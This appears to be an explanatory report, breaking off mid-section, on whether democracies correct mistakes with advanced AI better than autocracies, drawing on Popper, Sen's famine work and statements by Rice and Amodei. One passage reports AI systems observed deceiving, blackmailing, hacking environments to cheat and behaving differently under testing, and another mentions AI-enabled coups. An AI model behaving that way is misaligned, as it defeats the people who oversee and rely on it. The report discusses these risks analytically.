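# Error correction and free inquiry as arguments for democratic control of advanced AI

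## The argument and its seven premises

The error-correction argument for democratic control of advanced AI is that powerful AI systems are safer in democracies because democracies notice and reverse their mistakes sooner than autocracies do. It rests partly on the premise that nobody can foresee everything that will go wrong with AI, and partly on older ideas about political institutions. The philosopher Karl Popper valued democracy because it lets citizens remove bad governments and undo bad policies, and the economist Amartya Sen credited elections and a free press with preventing famine. On this view, people will make mistakes with AI as they do in other fields, and safety depends on whether others can point out those mistakes and get them corrected.

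Condoleezza Rice, the former US Secretary of State who now directs the Hoover Institution at Stanford University, gave a short version of the argument in *The future of emerging technologies*, a Stanford Engineering podcast episode released on 7 November 2025. Mistakes with AI will happen, she said, but "I would rather have those mistakes take place in a democracy", where Congress will hold hearings and reporters will investigate. She expected China to hide its AI failures and lie about them, as she said it had with COVID-19. She gave this as one reason for favouring a "light touch" on regulation.

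Rice had made much the same case in February 2025, in the week of an international AI summit in Paris. According to Fox News' *America must win AI race against 'great competitor' China, Condoleezza Rice warns*, she accepted that regulation would come but did not want it to stop innovation. At a 2026 conference of the bank BNY, reported by Funds Society, she put more weight on the limits of prediction. She argued that it will never be possible to predict all the problems AI will create, so it is better for the work to go on in an open society with investigative journalism and institutional checks. ("Open society" is Popper's term for a society whose institutions allow people to criticise and change its rulers, laws and beliefs.) She again wanted minimal regulation, but also a framework that would align AI developers, infrastructure providers and the federal government in order to avoid "an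 AI 9/11". This significantly qualifies her argument, because hearings and investigations come after a disaster, and avoiding one altogether requires prevention as well as correction.

Other advocates of a democratic lead in AI give different reasons. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, argued in a July 2024 op-ed that the United States and its allies would spread the technology's benefits, while governments that "don't share our values" would use it to entrench and expand their power (reported in Ma 2024, *Sam Altman issues call to arms to ensure ‘democratic AI’ will defeat ‘authoritarian AI’*). Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, bases his case in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* on the danger that autocracies will use powerful AI for surveillance, repression and conquest.

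The case of a well-meaning autocrat shows the difference. A ruler with good values and no wish to take away anyone's freedom would largely answer both Altman's and Amodei's arguments. The error-correction argument would still count against him, because his subordinates may be afraid to bring him bad news and nobody could vote him out for ignoring it. It also requires less of democracies, whose leaders may be as foolish and self-interested as any others, provided that other people can expose and overrule them.

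### What the terms mean

In this report, a democracy is a state with competitive elections, legal opposition and a relatively free press. An autocracy is a state whose citizens cannot remove their rulers through competitive elections and whose rulers can suppress criticism. States vary a good deal within each category and sometimes move between them. Carnegie Endowment's *AI and Democracy* (2026) reports a recent count of 88 democracies and 91 autocracies, the first time in twenty years that autocracies had outnumbered democracies. Advanced AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems and the more capable successors their developers aim to build. Free inquiry is the freedom to investigate, publish and criticise without permission from the people whose work is being examined.

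Error correction has four steps: noticing a mistake, making it known, deciding to act on it, and reversing it. Suppose hospitals in several cities use an AI system to sort emergency patients, and the system underestimates the urgency of heart attacks in younger women. A nurse or a statistician has to spot the pattern. The finding has to become known outside the hospital, even though managers and the supplier may prefer to keep it quiet. A company, a regulator or a legislature has to decide that the fault is worth fixing. Someone then has to withdraw or repair the system and change the routines that hospitals have built around it. If any step fails, patients will keep dying because of the same fault.

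Two measures of time follow from this. Correction time runs from the start of a mistake to its reversal. Disclosure lag runs from an incident, or from its discovery by those responsible, to when the public learns of it. A short disclosure lag does not guarantee a short correction time. Rice's two examples belong mostly to the early part of the process. Investigative reporters notice mistakes and publicize them, and a congressional hearing can force out more information and put pressure on decision-makers, but neither withdraws a faulty system.

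"Democratic control" is also ambiguous. It can mean that developers build AI in a democracy, or that the people who build and use AI answer to voters through laws, regulators and elected governments. Often only one of these is true. *Artificial intelligence and democracy* (2025) describes an oligopoly of technology companies that controls almost every stage of AI development, with minimal public oversight. Most of the leading firms nevertheless have their headquarters in a democracy. Conversely, a democracy that imports a foreign model can make the companies that deploy it answer to its own courts and regulators. It can also be hard to say where AI is built since, as Amodei points out, companies operating in democracies have often built large data centres in less democratic countries.

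Rice's statement is about where AI is built, but the mechanism she relies on requires that its builders answer to the public. A laboratory in California gains very little from any hearings Congress might hold if no reporter, regulator or legislator can examine its work. Her host suggested that four or five companies hold most of the power in AI and that government and universities have only a little control over them. Rice replied that she was content for the big computing companies to lead. She said that many of their leaders are good citizens and that the government should not ask the companies to act as its arms. That may be a sensible view of industrial policy, but it answers the host's worry by relying on the character of executives, which an argument about institutions was supposed to make unnecessary.

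### The premises

Set out in full, the argument has seven premises:

1. The builders of advanced AI will make serious mistakes that they cannot foresee.
2. Free inquiry reveals mistakes sooner.
3. Rulers whom voters can remove correct mistakes sooner.
4. Autocracies conceal their mistakes and delay correcting them.
5. Mistakes with AI stay correctable long enough for this difference to matter.
6. Democratic institutions reach the people and companies that build AI.
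7. Those institutions keep working as AI spreads.

The argument has to begin with unforeseeable mistakes, because if planners could list the dangers of AI beforehand, a careful autocracy could guard against them as well as a democracy could, and perhaps more quickly. The evidence that such mistakes will occur is fairly strong. Amodei, who has a commercial interest in presenting his products as reliable, writes that AI systems have proved unpredictable and hard to control, and that researchers have observed deception, blackmail and cheating by hacking software environments. He compares training a model to growing something rather than building it. He also warns that a fault can arise in training and stay hidden in tests or small-scale use, because models behave differently in different circumstances. If he is right, developers will discover some mistakes only after release, when outsiders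 can help find them. This establishes only that there will be mistakes to correct, and does not favour one kind of government over another.

Free inquiry by journalists, scientists and opposition politicians mainly finds and publicises mistakes, while elections give governments a motive to correct them. That motive often takes effect well before polling day, since a minister who expects to lose office over a scandal has reason to deal with it early. Either mechanism can fail while the other works. Newspapers can publicise a fault for years without any party caring to fix it, and voters can remove a government for reasons unconnected with its errors. The argument depends on both mechanisms, so it requires more than the usual case for a free press.

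The argument needs a fourth premise because an autocratic government could collect information in private and, once convinced of a danger, order a shutdown overnight without a debate or a lawsuit. The fourth premise is that this does not usually happen. The historian Yuval Noah Harari gives one reason in his book *Nexus* (2024). According to Philosophy Now's review, *Nexus by Yuval Noah Harari*, he argues that totalitarian systems send all information to a centre that cannot deal with so much of it, and that they lack mechanisms for correcting the serious mistakes that result. Ben Buchanan, a former White House adviser on AI, suggests in GZERO Media's *Can the US beat China at AI?* that China may be dangerously overconfident in its ability to control AI. Rice offers only the example of COVID-19, and one case cannot establish how autocracies generally behave.

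The first four premises could apply equally to other technologies, such as dams or vaccines. AI may differ at the fifth, because correction takes time and some mistakes do not allow it. An irreversible mistake is one that no later decision can undo without unacceptable harm or expense. As an extreme possibility, Amodei describes a powerful AI system helping someone to create "mirror" bacteria, organisms whose molecules have the opposite handedness to those of all known life. These might spread without anything able to break them down, and a later inquiry into how they were created would be of little use. A more ordinary difficulty is that AI may advance faster than governments can respond. In another 2026 essay, Amodei writes of a "slow and rickety policy apparatus" and fears that early government action is at least a year out of step with AI's progress.

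The sixth premise is that existing democratic oversight does not automatically extend to the people making the most consequential decisions about AI. In GZERO Media's *The high-stakes race to control AI, with Ben Buchanan*, Buchanan discusses how hard it is to regulate a technology that private companies largely control. Amodei thinks ordinary corporate governance, which exists to protect shareholders and prevent abuses such as fraud, is unlikely to be adequate for AI companies. If both are right, someone has to extend democratic oversight to these decision-makers, by law or otherwise.

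The seventh premise is that democracies able to oversee AI companies well today will not lose that ability because of AI itself. But the Carnegie Endowment sees threats from AI, as well as opportunities, in areas including elections and public deliberation. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* concludes that a small group could use advanced AI to seize power even in an established democracy. Amodei notes that AI tools need very few people to operate them, so a government could get round safeguards that have depended on soldiers and officials refusing to cooperate. He adds that some of these safeguards are already eroding in some democracies. He also worries that citizens would lose leverage if AI did most of the work, since governments have had to heed them partly because the economy could not run without them. These risks are a problem for anyone who wants democracies to build AI as fast as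 possible, because doing so could damage the institutions that were supposed to make it safe.

### Two conclusions

People who accept all seven premises may conclude only that democracies correct mistakes with AI better than autocracies do. They may also draw the much stronger conclusion that democracies correct these mistakes before the damage becomes irreversible or intolerable.

Suppose that a democracy needs two years to correct a certain kind of AI mistake and an autocracy needs five. If the mistake stays reversible for ten years, both will correct it, and the democracy will spare its people three years of harm. If it stays reversible for three years, only the democracy will correct it. If it stays reversible for one, neither will. The comparative conclusion, that the democracy needs less time than the autocracy, is true in all three cases. The stronger conclusion requires at least that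 the democracy can correct the mistake while it is still reversible, which is false in the last case. Historical comparisons between democracies and autocracies mainly provide evidence about how quickly each corrects mistakes. How long a mistake stays reversible depends on the technology, so studies of famines or reactor accidents can't establish it.

The comparative conclusion is also limited because it helps to choose between a democratic and an autocratic developer only if just one of them will build advanced AI. Rice describes a race between two developers, in which the loser also builds AI and makes mistakes, some of which may cross borders. To conclude that better correction at home makes the world safer, one has to assume that the most dangerous mistakes will occur in the leader's systems, or that the leader can restrain or protect everyone else. Neither assumption follows from the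 seven premises, though the first is plausible if danger grows with capability.

Rice's case for a light touch depends on the stronger conclusion. If a democracy would correct a mistake sooner than China, that is a reason to want the democracy in front, but it doesn't show that the democracy can do without precautions. Regulation can also be part of error correction. Reporters learn more when the law requires companies to disclose incidents, and a legislature that wants to act on what it heard in a hearing will often have to pass a law. Others who want a democratic lead have drawn different conclusions. Amodei asks for transparency requirements now and more targeted rules as the evidence of danger becomes clearer, and Buchanan, in the GZERO Media interview, argues that the United States should build a lead over China and then use it to prioritise safety.

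The race with China has also worked against correction before. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* recounts that in 2018, after the Cambridge Analytica scandal over the misuse of Facebook users' data, Mark Zuckerberg told the US Senate that restricting American innovation in areas such as facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese competitors. The scandal was public and the senators were holding a hearing, as Rice would wish, but Zuckerberg used competition with China to argue against acting on the scandal.

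## Popper on removable governments and reversible reforms

Karl Popper wrote *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945) in New Zealand and called it his "war effort". Much of the book attacks Plato, Hegel and Marx, whose ideas he thought had prepared the way for totalitarianism. The error-correction argument draws on his proposal to change the basic question of political philosophy. As Cornelissen (2014) recounts in *Politics between philosophy and polemics*, Popper blamed Plato for the question "Who should rule?" Anyone who answers it with the wisest, the workers or the people still has to hope that these rulers will turn out to be good. Popper asked instead how to organise institutions so that bad or incompetent rulers cannot do too much damage.

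Popper argued partly from prudence, since even people who want the best rulers should prepare for the worst. He also thought that any theory of unlimited sovereignty could defeat itself. The wisest man may decide that the best man should rule, the best man may hand power to the majority, and the majority may vote for a tyrant. Someone who cares only about who is entitled to power has no grounds to object to any of these steps.

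Popper divided governments into democracies and tyrannies. People can remove a democratic government without bloodshed, for example through a general election, but they can remove a tyranny only by a successful revolution, which in most cases means not at all. He added that a democracy needs social traditions that make it hard for those in power to destroy its institutions. Without this requirement, a government could count as democratic while it rewrote the electoral law to make its own defeat impossible.

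Popper's defence of democracy is modest. In *From the archives*, a restatement for The Economist, Popper (1988) declined to claim that majorities are usually right. He called dismissing governments by majority vote a very imperfect procedure, but said there was no better one. He also objected to well-meaning autocrats, because even one who governed well would take away everyone else's responsibility for public affairs.

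Dismissing a government can teach a lesson only if voters know whom to blame. In *On the Theory of Democracy*, an essay for Der Spiegel (1987), Popper argued for two-party systems on this ground. Coalition partners can each disown a decision, he thought, whereas a large party that suffers a clear defeat has to ask what it did wrong. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* objects that the American system he admired usually divides power between the parties. A voter angry about an AI accident might reasonably blame a president who did not enforce a rule, a Senate that blocked a stricter one, or neither.

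### Trial and error in politics

Popper was a philosopher of science before he wrote about politics. He argued that no number of successful predictions can prove a general theory, because the next observation may contradict it, but that a failed prediction can show that something in the theory is wrong. He thought that scientists make progress by proposing bold conjectures and trying to refute them, and that knowledge of society grows in the same way. A new law is a guess about how people will respond to it, and its consequences test that guess.

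Popper's political conclusions follow fairly directly from the premise that nobody knows in advance which policies will work. Rulers will sometimes adopt harmful policies in good faith, and they will learn of the harm only if the people who suffer it can say so and critics can dispute the official explanation. Rulers also have reasons to defend their own policies, so others must be able to replace rulers who refuse to change course. On Cornelissen's reading, Popper saw democracy as the Socratic spirit of self-criticism in institutional form.

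Popper also gave a reason to think that important mistakes will be unforeseeable, which is the first premise of the case for democratic control of AI. New knowledge changes what people do. Nobody can know today what people will discover tomorrow, or they would have discovered it already, so nobody can predict the future course of society. AI research is an especially clear case, since its results are new knowledge that may in turn speed up other discoveries. But the argument rules out only a complete forecast. An engineer who cannot predict what the next model will do may still know, without testing it, that a model with control of a power grid could shut the grid down.

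An election is a very crude experiment because voters pass a single judgement on hundreds of policies. The physicist David Deutsch partly addresses this problem in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) by applying Popper's criterion to policies as well as rulers. He argues that good institutions make it as easy as possible to detect that a ruler or policy is a mistake and to remove it without violence. Deutsch thinks most of this correction happens between elections, as people propose, criticise and drop ideas. He is also suspicious of compromises that no party believed in, because when one fails, no party has to conclude that its own ideas were wrong.

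In *Nexus*, Yuval Noah Harari calls the means by which an institution finds and admits its own errors "self-correcting mechanisms". He contrasts the Ten Commandments, which take slavery for granted and include no procedure for changing them, with the US Constitution, which also accommodated slavery but let later generations amend it. But Americans abolished slavery by amendment only at the end of a civil war that killed more than 600,000 people. By then the amendment procedure had existed for over seventy years without ending slavery peacefully.

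Harari applies the idea to AI. He doubts that rules written in advance will be enough, because AI systems can learn and act in ways their designers did not foresee, and he wants standing institutions that can identify new dangers and respond to them. This is more demanding than Condoleezza Rice's position, which relies largely on existing reporters and congressional committees. Harari also fears that people will not survive some errors to learn from them.

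### Piecemeal and utopian engineering

Piecemeal social engineering is Popper's term for reform in steps small enough that people can undo them and trace their effects. The reformer changes one institution at a time and tries to remedy a specific evil, such as unemployment or disease. Popper's examples included health insurance, arbitration courts and educational reform. Utopian engineering, by contrast, tries to rebuild a whole society according to a blueprint.

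Popper's main objection to the utopian approach is that reformers can learn little from it. Suppose a government changes ten policies at once, including those on schools, taxes and farm prices, and child mortality rises the following year. Any one of the policies may be responsible, or any combination of them, which gives 1,023 possible explanations even without counting outside causes such as the weather or a new disease. The supporters of each policy can blame the other nine. If the government had changed only farm prices, and only in some provinces, it could have compared those provinces with the rest.

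The number of changes is only part of the problem. Agronomists often vary several treatments in one experiment, and they can separate the effects because they give different combinations to different plots of land. A government that changes everything everywhere has nothing to compare the results with.

Popper also expected utopian planners to suppress the criticism they most needed. Rebuilding a society inconveniences many people for a long time, so planners need enough power to override complaints, and people who fear that power will not tell them about their failures. Planners can also choose a poor measure of success. Alexander (2024), in *The Open Society as an Enemy*, describes Soviet planners who judged success by the quantity of raw material used. Workers responded by making sofas bigger and chandeliers so heavy that they risked falling from the ceiling. Nikita Khrushchev complained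 about this in 1957, but his remedy was to have central planners set prices too.

Utopian engineering is easier to recognise afterwards than at the time. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, when Popper wrote *The Open Society* he regarded the early Soviet experiments as piecemeal. He had thought the revolution progressive, and the outside world did not yet know the full extent of its horrors. If Popper could misapply his own distinction so badly, people who apply it to AI should expect to disagree.

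Alexander, a philosopher who wants to defend the open society, thinks Popper offered a false choice between mending single institutions and rebuilding everything. Reformers can also tackle connected problems together, an approach he calls multifaceted social engineering. He borrows a picture from evolutionary biology, a landscape in which height represents how well a society is doing. A walker who only goes uphill will stop at the top of the nearest hill, even if there is a much higher one across the valley. AI regulation could present the same problem. A licensing law without trained inspectors might only cause delay, and inspectors who cannot refuse a licence might only cost money. A reformer who tried each measure alone would then abandon both, even though together they would do a great deal of good.

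Alexander's historical examples are Franklin Roosevelt's New Deal and the reforms of Clement Attlee's government in Britain after the Second World War. A follower of Popper can accept both, even though they were large, because elected governments carried them out and opponents could reverse one part without destroying the rest. The US Supreme Court struck down the National Industrial Recovery Act, a central part of the New Deal, in 1935, but Social Security survived. In the 1950s the Conservatives returned most of Britain's steel industry to private owners but kept the National Health Service.

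Alexander's view that things may properly get worse for a while before they get better is more disputable. A government whose plan has failed can always say that the improvement is still to come. Reformers can guard against this by announcing in advance which results would make them stop, and by letting someone else decide whether those results have occurred. They also need some reason to believe that the better outcome is possible. Roosevelt and Attlee could look at earlier social insurance schemes in other countries, but nobody has such a precedent for a society transformed by AI.

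### A staged release and a national programme

By Popper's test, a change should be small, traceable and reversible. A staged release of an AI system can meet all three conditions. Suppose a company's model has 100 million users who each hold 20 conversations a month with it, and a new version gives dangerous medical advice in one conversation in 100,000. If 500 people try the new version first, they will hold 10,000 conversations in a month, and the fault will have only about a one in ten chance of appearing at all. If the company then extends the new version to 1% of its users, about 200 cases will occur in a month, perhaps enough for someone to recognise a pattern. Releasing it to everyone immediately would have caused about 20,000 cases in a month.

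The company can trace the fault to the new version if it changes nothing else and compares these users with users who still have the old one. If it replaces the model, the safety filter and the rules on medical questions on the same day, it will have the same problem as the government with its ten policies. It can undo the release by switching users back if the model runs on its own computers. Once it publishes the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, other people will have copies that it cannot recall.

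Even a careful release may fall short of what Popper wanted, because the company is testing its own conjecture. If outsiders never learn about the 200 cases, the company can decide privately that they do not matter. Small steps can also add up to wholesale change without the planners and blueprints Popper was writing about. When several companies each release a better model every few months, every release may pass the test while schools, offices and newspapers change together in ways that nobody chose or can trace to a particular product.

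Suppose that an elected government gathers the country's best researchers and most of its computing power into a national programme to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual work. The programme's size alone would not make it utopian. The Apollo programme was enormous, but it left American courts, schools and markets much as they were, and NASA flew a series of test missions before attempting a landing. Researchers on a superintelligence programme could also proceed by stages, with tests after each round of training and someone with the authority to stop.

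How the government plans to use the result matters more. If it wants superintelligence to run much of the economy, transform the armed forces and settle the contest with a foreign rival, it plans to change many institutions at once, relying on a system whose behaviour nobody has seen before. Economists would struggle to separate the effects of these changes, and a country that depended on the system might be unable to give it up. The government would also want to keep secrets from its rivals, which would mean keeping them from domestic critics too. Popper thought that utopian planning tends to concentrate power even when the planners officially embrace democracy. Voters could dismiss the government and still be unable to reverse what it had done.

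A national superintelligence programme would therefore be utopian engineering, even in a democracy, if it committed the country to widespread use before anyone had tried the system on a limited scale. A legislature could avoid this by voting separately on research, limited use and wider use, as long as it was really able to reject each one. A race makes that harder, since every pause gives a rival time to catch up.

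Staging would not resolve Cornelissen's objection to Popper's whole approach. Trial and error can show which means achieve an agreed end, but he argues that Popper's scientific model of reason cannot account for how people choose their ends. Even if tests showed that a superintelligent system does exactly what its operators intend, they could not settle whether citizens should want it to exist.

### From open society to democracy

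A society might protect criticism without holding competitive elections, or hold elections in which a majority votes to silence its critics. Popper nevertheless moves easily from the open society to democracy, as do people who make the error-correction argument, and many others treat the two as equivalent. Royer and Matei (2023), in *Open Society Unresolved*, stress that the open society has always been a vague and contested idea.

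In *The More Democracy, the Better*, the philosopher Cristian López (2024) goes further and argues that today's relatively open societies are open despite being democratic. He relies on public choice theory, which applies economists' ideas about incentives to politics. Learning about candidates and policies takes time, and a single vote almost never decides an election. If a voter has a one-in-ten-million chance of deciding the result, and the better candidate would be worth $10,000 to her, her expected gain from voting correctly is a tenth of a cent, which gives her no selfish reason to spend an evening reading about AI regulation.

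An election can pick the better candidate even if most voters are ignorant. Suppose that 98% of a million voters choose at random between two candidates and 2% know which is better. The random votes will split almost evenly, so the 20,000 informed voters will decide the election. But López, following the economist Bryan Caplan, thinks that uninformed voters share biases, for example against markets and foreigners. If just over 51% of the uninformed voters in this example favour the worse candidate, they will cancel out the informed voters.

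Caplan adds that people enjoy their political beliefs and that holding false ones does them almost no harm, since one vote changes so little. The harm from a bad policy falls on everybody, including those who voted against it, so a majority may keep supporting a mistake such as price controls. Voters may also punish the wrong people. López imagines a government that lifts its predecessor's price controls and is then blamed for the price rises that follow.

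One Popperian reply, found in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that Popper's theory never depended on a well-informed public. On this view, voters only have to remove bad rulers, and they should be compared with people who cannot remove theirs. López accepts that elections seem to help prevent violence and that voters judge governments on their record. But this reply does not answer his point about blame. Removing a government corrects a mistake only if its successor handles the problem differently, and a successor elected through a misunderstanding may not.

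Deutsch and Harari have a better answer, because they treat elections as one mechanism among several. Harari argues that elections establish what most people want, not what is true, so democracies also need courts, journalists and scientists who can contradict the majority. Opposition politicians and reporters also have much stronger incentives than ordinary voters to expose a minister's blunder, since doing so may win the politician office or make the reporter's name. Most citizens then need to know only that there has been a scandal, which takes far less than an evening's reading. This helps less with harms that are too gradual or scattered to cause a scandal.

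López would rather rely on free markets, in which people bear the consequences of their own decisions. Customers can correct some faults in AI faster than a legislature could, by abandoning a chatbot that gives bad answers. But if a company releases a model that helps criminals attack hospitals, much of the harm will fall on patients, many of whom were never its customers. By López's own standard, this is a reason to make the company pay or to restrict what it can release, and someone has to make and enforce those rules.

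Hong Kong's history also counts against relying on markets to keep a society open. For decades the city had some of the freest markets in the world, independent courts and a lively press, but never a government that its residents could vote out. In 2020 Beijing imposed a national security law. The newspaper *Apple Daily* closed the following year after police raided its offices and arrested its executives, and residents could not vote out the officials responsible.

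## Sen on famine, elections and a free press

Popper gave reasons to expect that a government will correct its mistakes if voters can remove it. The best-known evidence for this comes from Amartya Sen's work on famine. Sen (1999), in *Democracy as a Universal Value*, claimed that there has never been a "substantial famine" in "any independent and democratic country with a relatively free press". His examples of famines elsewhere include those in the Soviet Union in the 1930s, in Ethiopia, Somalia and North Korea, in Ireland and India "under alien rule", and in China during the Great Leap Forward, when faulty policies stayed in place for three years. He contrasted these with India in 1973 and with Botswana and Zimbabwe in the early 1980s, poor democracies that suffered natural disasters but still fed their people.

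This claim depends heavily on its qualifiers. "Substantial" allows for small famines, and "independent" excludes colonies, even those of a democracy. No press is perfectly free, and "relatively free" doesn't specify how free it has to be. In his book *Development as Freedom*, Sen wrote instead that no famine has ever happened in a "functioning multiparty democracy", which drops "substantial" and "independent" but adds "functioning".

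Sen uses "famine" to mean a sudden collapse in some people's ability to get food, not the hunger that many poor people suffer every year. It can happen without a general shortage. Bengal had more food in 1943 than in 1941, when there was no famine, but prices rose far beyond what rural labourers could pay, and by Sen's estimate about three million people died. If the victims mainly lack money, a government can save them by paying them to build roads or dig wells. Suppose a drought wipes out the earnings of the poorest tenth of a population, who normally receive 3% of national income. Replacing those earnings for a year would cost 3% of national income, which even a poor country can usually find or borrow. Sen therefore thinks famines are easy to prevent if a government makes a serious effort.

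### Information and incentive

Sen gives two reasons why democratic governments make the effort to prevent famine. First, reporters who describe empty markets and families on the move alert the government to a crisis that its own officials may have missed or played down. Sen has called a free press and an active opposition the best early-warning system a threatened country can have. Second, a government that faces elections, opposition parties and critical newspapers expects to suffer politically if people starve, so it acts even if its ministers care little about the poor.

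Together these mechanisms cover the first three of the four steps of error correction. Sen needs no special mechanism for the fourth, reversing the mistake, because relief is cheap and officials know how to provide it.

A country can also have a fairly free press without elections. Nigeria was under military rule during its famine of 1973–74, but its newspapers were fairly free. In *Democracy, News Media, and Famine Prevention*, Myhrvold-Hanssen (2003) credits the newspapers with a crucial role in getting help to the drought-stricken north.

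Major famines became rarer in India before independence, which complicates Sen's summary that famines disappeared suddenly once the country had a multiparty democracy and a free press. After 1880, British administrators drew up Famine Codes, which told local officials to watch for failing harvests and rising prices and to respond with public works. Major famines followed in 1896–97 and 1899–1900, but India then went more than forty years under British rule without another, until 1943. The Codes probably deserve some of the credit. But in 1943 the authorities in Bengal never declared a famine under the Codes, and no voter could punish them for it. Independent India inherited the procedure, and elections gave its governments an added reason to use it.

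### Newspapers and relief in the Indian states

Besley and Burgess tested both mechanisms in *The Political Economy of Government Responsiveness* (2002), using data from sixteen Indian states for 1958 to 1992. The states shared a national constitution but differed greatly in their politics and newspapers. Kerala averaged about 15 copies of newspapers and periodicals per 100 people, and Bihar about 2.

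Their model contains three kinds of politician. Altruists always help people in need, selfish politicians never do, and opportunists help when it will win them votes. Newspapers give opportunists more reason to help, because voters can reward only the efforts they hear about.

Besley and Burgess measured need by harvest size and flood damage to crops, and the response by how much grain the state government distributed and how much it spent on disaster relief. They compared each state with itself over time and adjusted for nationwide changes in each year, which ruled out fixed differences between states such as Kerala and Bihar as an explanation. A 1% rise in newspaper circulation was associated with 2.4% more public grain and 5.5% more relief spending. When food production fell by 10%, a state with median circulation increased its grain distribution by 1%, while a state at the 75th percentile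 increased it by 2.28%. Newspapers in regional languages accounted for the effect. English and Hindi papers made no detectable difference, and neither did a state's income.

The results for elections are more mixed. States distributed about 15% more grain in election years and the years before them, but the increase was no larger when the harvest was bad, so some of it may have been an attempt to buy votes. But governments responded more strongly to failed harvests and floods where turnout was higher and the parties were more evenly matched.

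Newspapers may sell best where government is already improving for other reasons. Besley and Burgess tried to correct for this by using only the part of circulation they could predict from newspaper ownership, and the effect grew larger. This works only if ownership doesn't influence relief in other ways, which is questionable in a country where political parties own some of the newspapers.

The response is also small compared with the losses. At the average levels in the data, a 10% fall in production is about 22 kilograms of grain per person, while a 2.28% increase in public distribution is less than half a kilogram. Relief aimed at the hungriest can save lives with fairly little grain, and traders, the central government and foreign donors also supply food, but the study measures relief rather than deaths. It is good evidence that newspapers make elected governments more responsive, but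 it can't show how those governments compare with autocracies, because every state in it belongs to a democracy.

### Famine deaths in 130 countries

Plümper and Neumayer (2007), in *Famine Mortality, Rational Political Inactivity, and International Food Aid*, made that comparison. They think Sen overlooks the people who pay for relief. Buying grain raises prices for consumers in other regions, allowing imports hurts farmers, and public works cost taxpayers money. A government that wants to stay in power will therefore do nothing if helping would lose it more support than neglect would. This can be true of an elected government when the victims are few.

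Plümper and Neumayer argue that autocracies and democracies differ mainly in whom they help during a famine. An autocrat can compensate the few powerful supporters who have lost money and ignore everyone else. An elected government usually has too many affected voters to compensate individually, so it tends to provide relief for all of them. Plümper and Neumayer therefore expected that people could still die of famine in democracies, but in smaller numbers.

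One study of 130 developing countries from 1972 to 2000 found 35 famines with recorded deaths, 9 in democracies and 26 in autocracies. Democracies had about a quarter of these famines, not far below their share of the countries, which was slightly under a third. The average death toll was about 43,000 in democracies and 82,000 in autocracies. After adjustment for income, population, civil war and other factors, each additional point on a seven-point scale of political rights was associated with roughly half as many deaths.

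The averages depend heavily on two cases. Sudan's 1988 famine, which killed 250,000 people, accounts for about two thirds of the deaths in democracies, and Bangladesh's 1974 famine, which killed 1.5 million, accounts for about 70% of those in autocracies. Bangladesh's classification is debatable. It had elected a multiparty parliament in March 1973 and became a one-party state only in January 1975, after the worst of the famine, although its government had already begun to restrict the press and the opposition. Counting Bangladesh as a democracy in 1974 would change the averages to about 190,000 deaths in democracies and 25,000 in autocracies.

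On the other hand, Plümper and Neumayer had to leave out North Korea's famine of the 1990s for lack of data, though it killed at least 600,000 people by the estimates they cite. Their statistical model is also harder to overturn than a pair of averages. Still, they do not claim their analysis is conclusive, and 35 famines are too few to settle the matter.

Their result on food aid is more directly relevant to Sen's mechanism. In an example where famine affects 16% of the population, their model predicts many deaths even in a democracy if no aid arrives. Moderate aid prevents those deaths in a democracy, but an autocracy needs far more, which fits their view that autocrats divert aid to their own supporters. Aid helps because the government no longer has to choose between the hungry and the people who would otherwise have paid to feed them.

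### Bihar, 1966–67

The drought in Bihar, a poor state of about 50 million people, shows the strengths and weaknesses of democratic correction. Sen and his frequent co-author Jean Drèze listed it among the famines that independent India averted. In nine of the state's seventeen districts, farmers produced less than half their normal output, and in five of those, less than 30%.

Party rivalry delayed relief. The Congress party governed both Bihar and India, but the central government thought the state's leaders incompetent, had fallen out with them, and at first refused to accept that the crisis was severe. The state government for its part refused to declare a famine before an election. It lost, and the new government declared one on 20 April 1967. (Plümper and Neumayer date the election to November 1967, which cannot be right, since the famine had been official for months by then. Bihar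 voted in February, as part of India's fourth general election.)

The election first delayed correction and then brought it about. As the vote approached, ministers had a reason to keep quiet, because declaring a famine would have drawn attention to their failure. The new ministers who took over after the election had nothing to lose by admitting how bad things were, and they did so about two months after the vote. This is Popper's mechanism, but voters couldn't use it until the scheduled election, and the main harvest had failed the previous autumn.

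About 2.5 million tons of grain, mostly American aid, eventually reached the affected areas, roughly half of what the state had asked for. Meanwhile, Indian governments kept a rule that stopped traders from moving grain between states. In August 1967, according to Myhrvold-Hanssen, rice cost 288 rupees a quintal (100 kilograms) in Bihar and less than 90 in Punjab. Lifting the rule would have lowered prices in Bihar at little public expense, but it would have raised them for consumers in Punjab, who could also vote.

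The press did not do especially well either. Myhrvold-Hanssen quotes the criticism that Bihar's newspapers accepted the official explanation that drought caused the whole crisis, even though the government's own statistics pointed to other causes.

Nobody knows how many people died in the Bihar famine. Some accounts held that no one had starved. The registered figures imply 1 extra death per thousand people in 1966 and 3.5 in 1967, from which Plümper and Neumayer derive a range of 50,000 to 175,000. These look more like separate totals for the two years than the ends of a range, and together they would come to 225,000. But officials recorded deaths so unreliably that the demographers Tim Dyson and Arup Maharatna thought the figures could neither establish a substantial excess nor rule one out. Infant deaths rose more in the districts worst hit by drought, which suggests that some of the excess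 was real. Drèze, writing alone, was much more cautious about Bihar than he had been when writing with Sen, and found "precious little evidence" for the self-congratulation that followed.

Even 225,000 deaths would be less than half of 1% of Bihar's population. History Ireland's *Demographic crisis* puts deaths in the Bengal famine of 1943–44 at over two million, more than 3% of the province's population of about 60 million. Bihar's harvest had also failed much more badly than Bengal's, so the comparison strongly favours independent India. It is harder to say how much of the difference was due to democracy and how much to American wheat.

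### Malawi and Niger

Malawi's 2002 famine is more troubling for Sen, because both of his mechanisms seem to have been working. Rubin (2008), in *The Malawi 2002 Famine*, describes a country with competitive elections since 1994 and a fairly free press, although the state controlled the main radio stations. Floods cut the maize crop by about 30% in 2001, and that August the agriculture minister warned foreign donors that a food crisis was coming. A former deputy minister worried that the government would struggle to win votes in 2004 if it handled the crisis badly. People still starved, and estimates of the deaths range from 300 to 85,000.

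Rubin puts much of the blame on relations with donors. The World Bank, the International Monetary Fund and the European Union had urged the government to sell part of its grain reserve. People with political connections allegedly bought much of the grain cheaply and resold it after prices soared. An American-funded early-warning network still reported a food surplus in January 2002, partly because it relied on inflated figures for cassava, a crop that the government and American officials had been promoting. Donors who suspected corruption held back money as the crisis grew.

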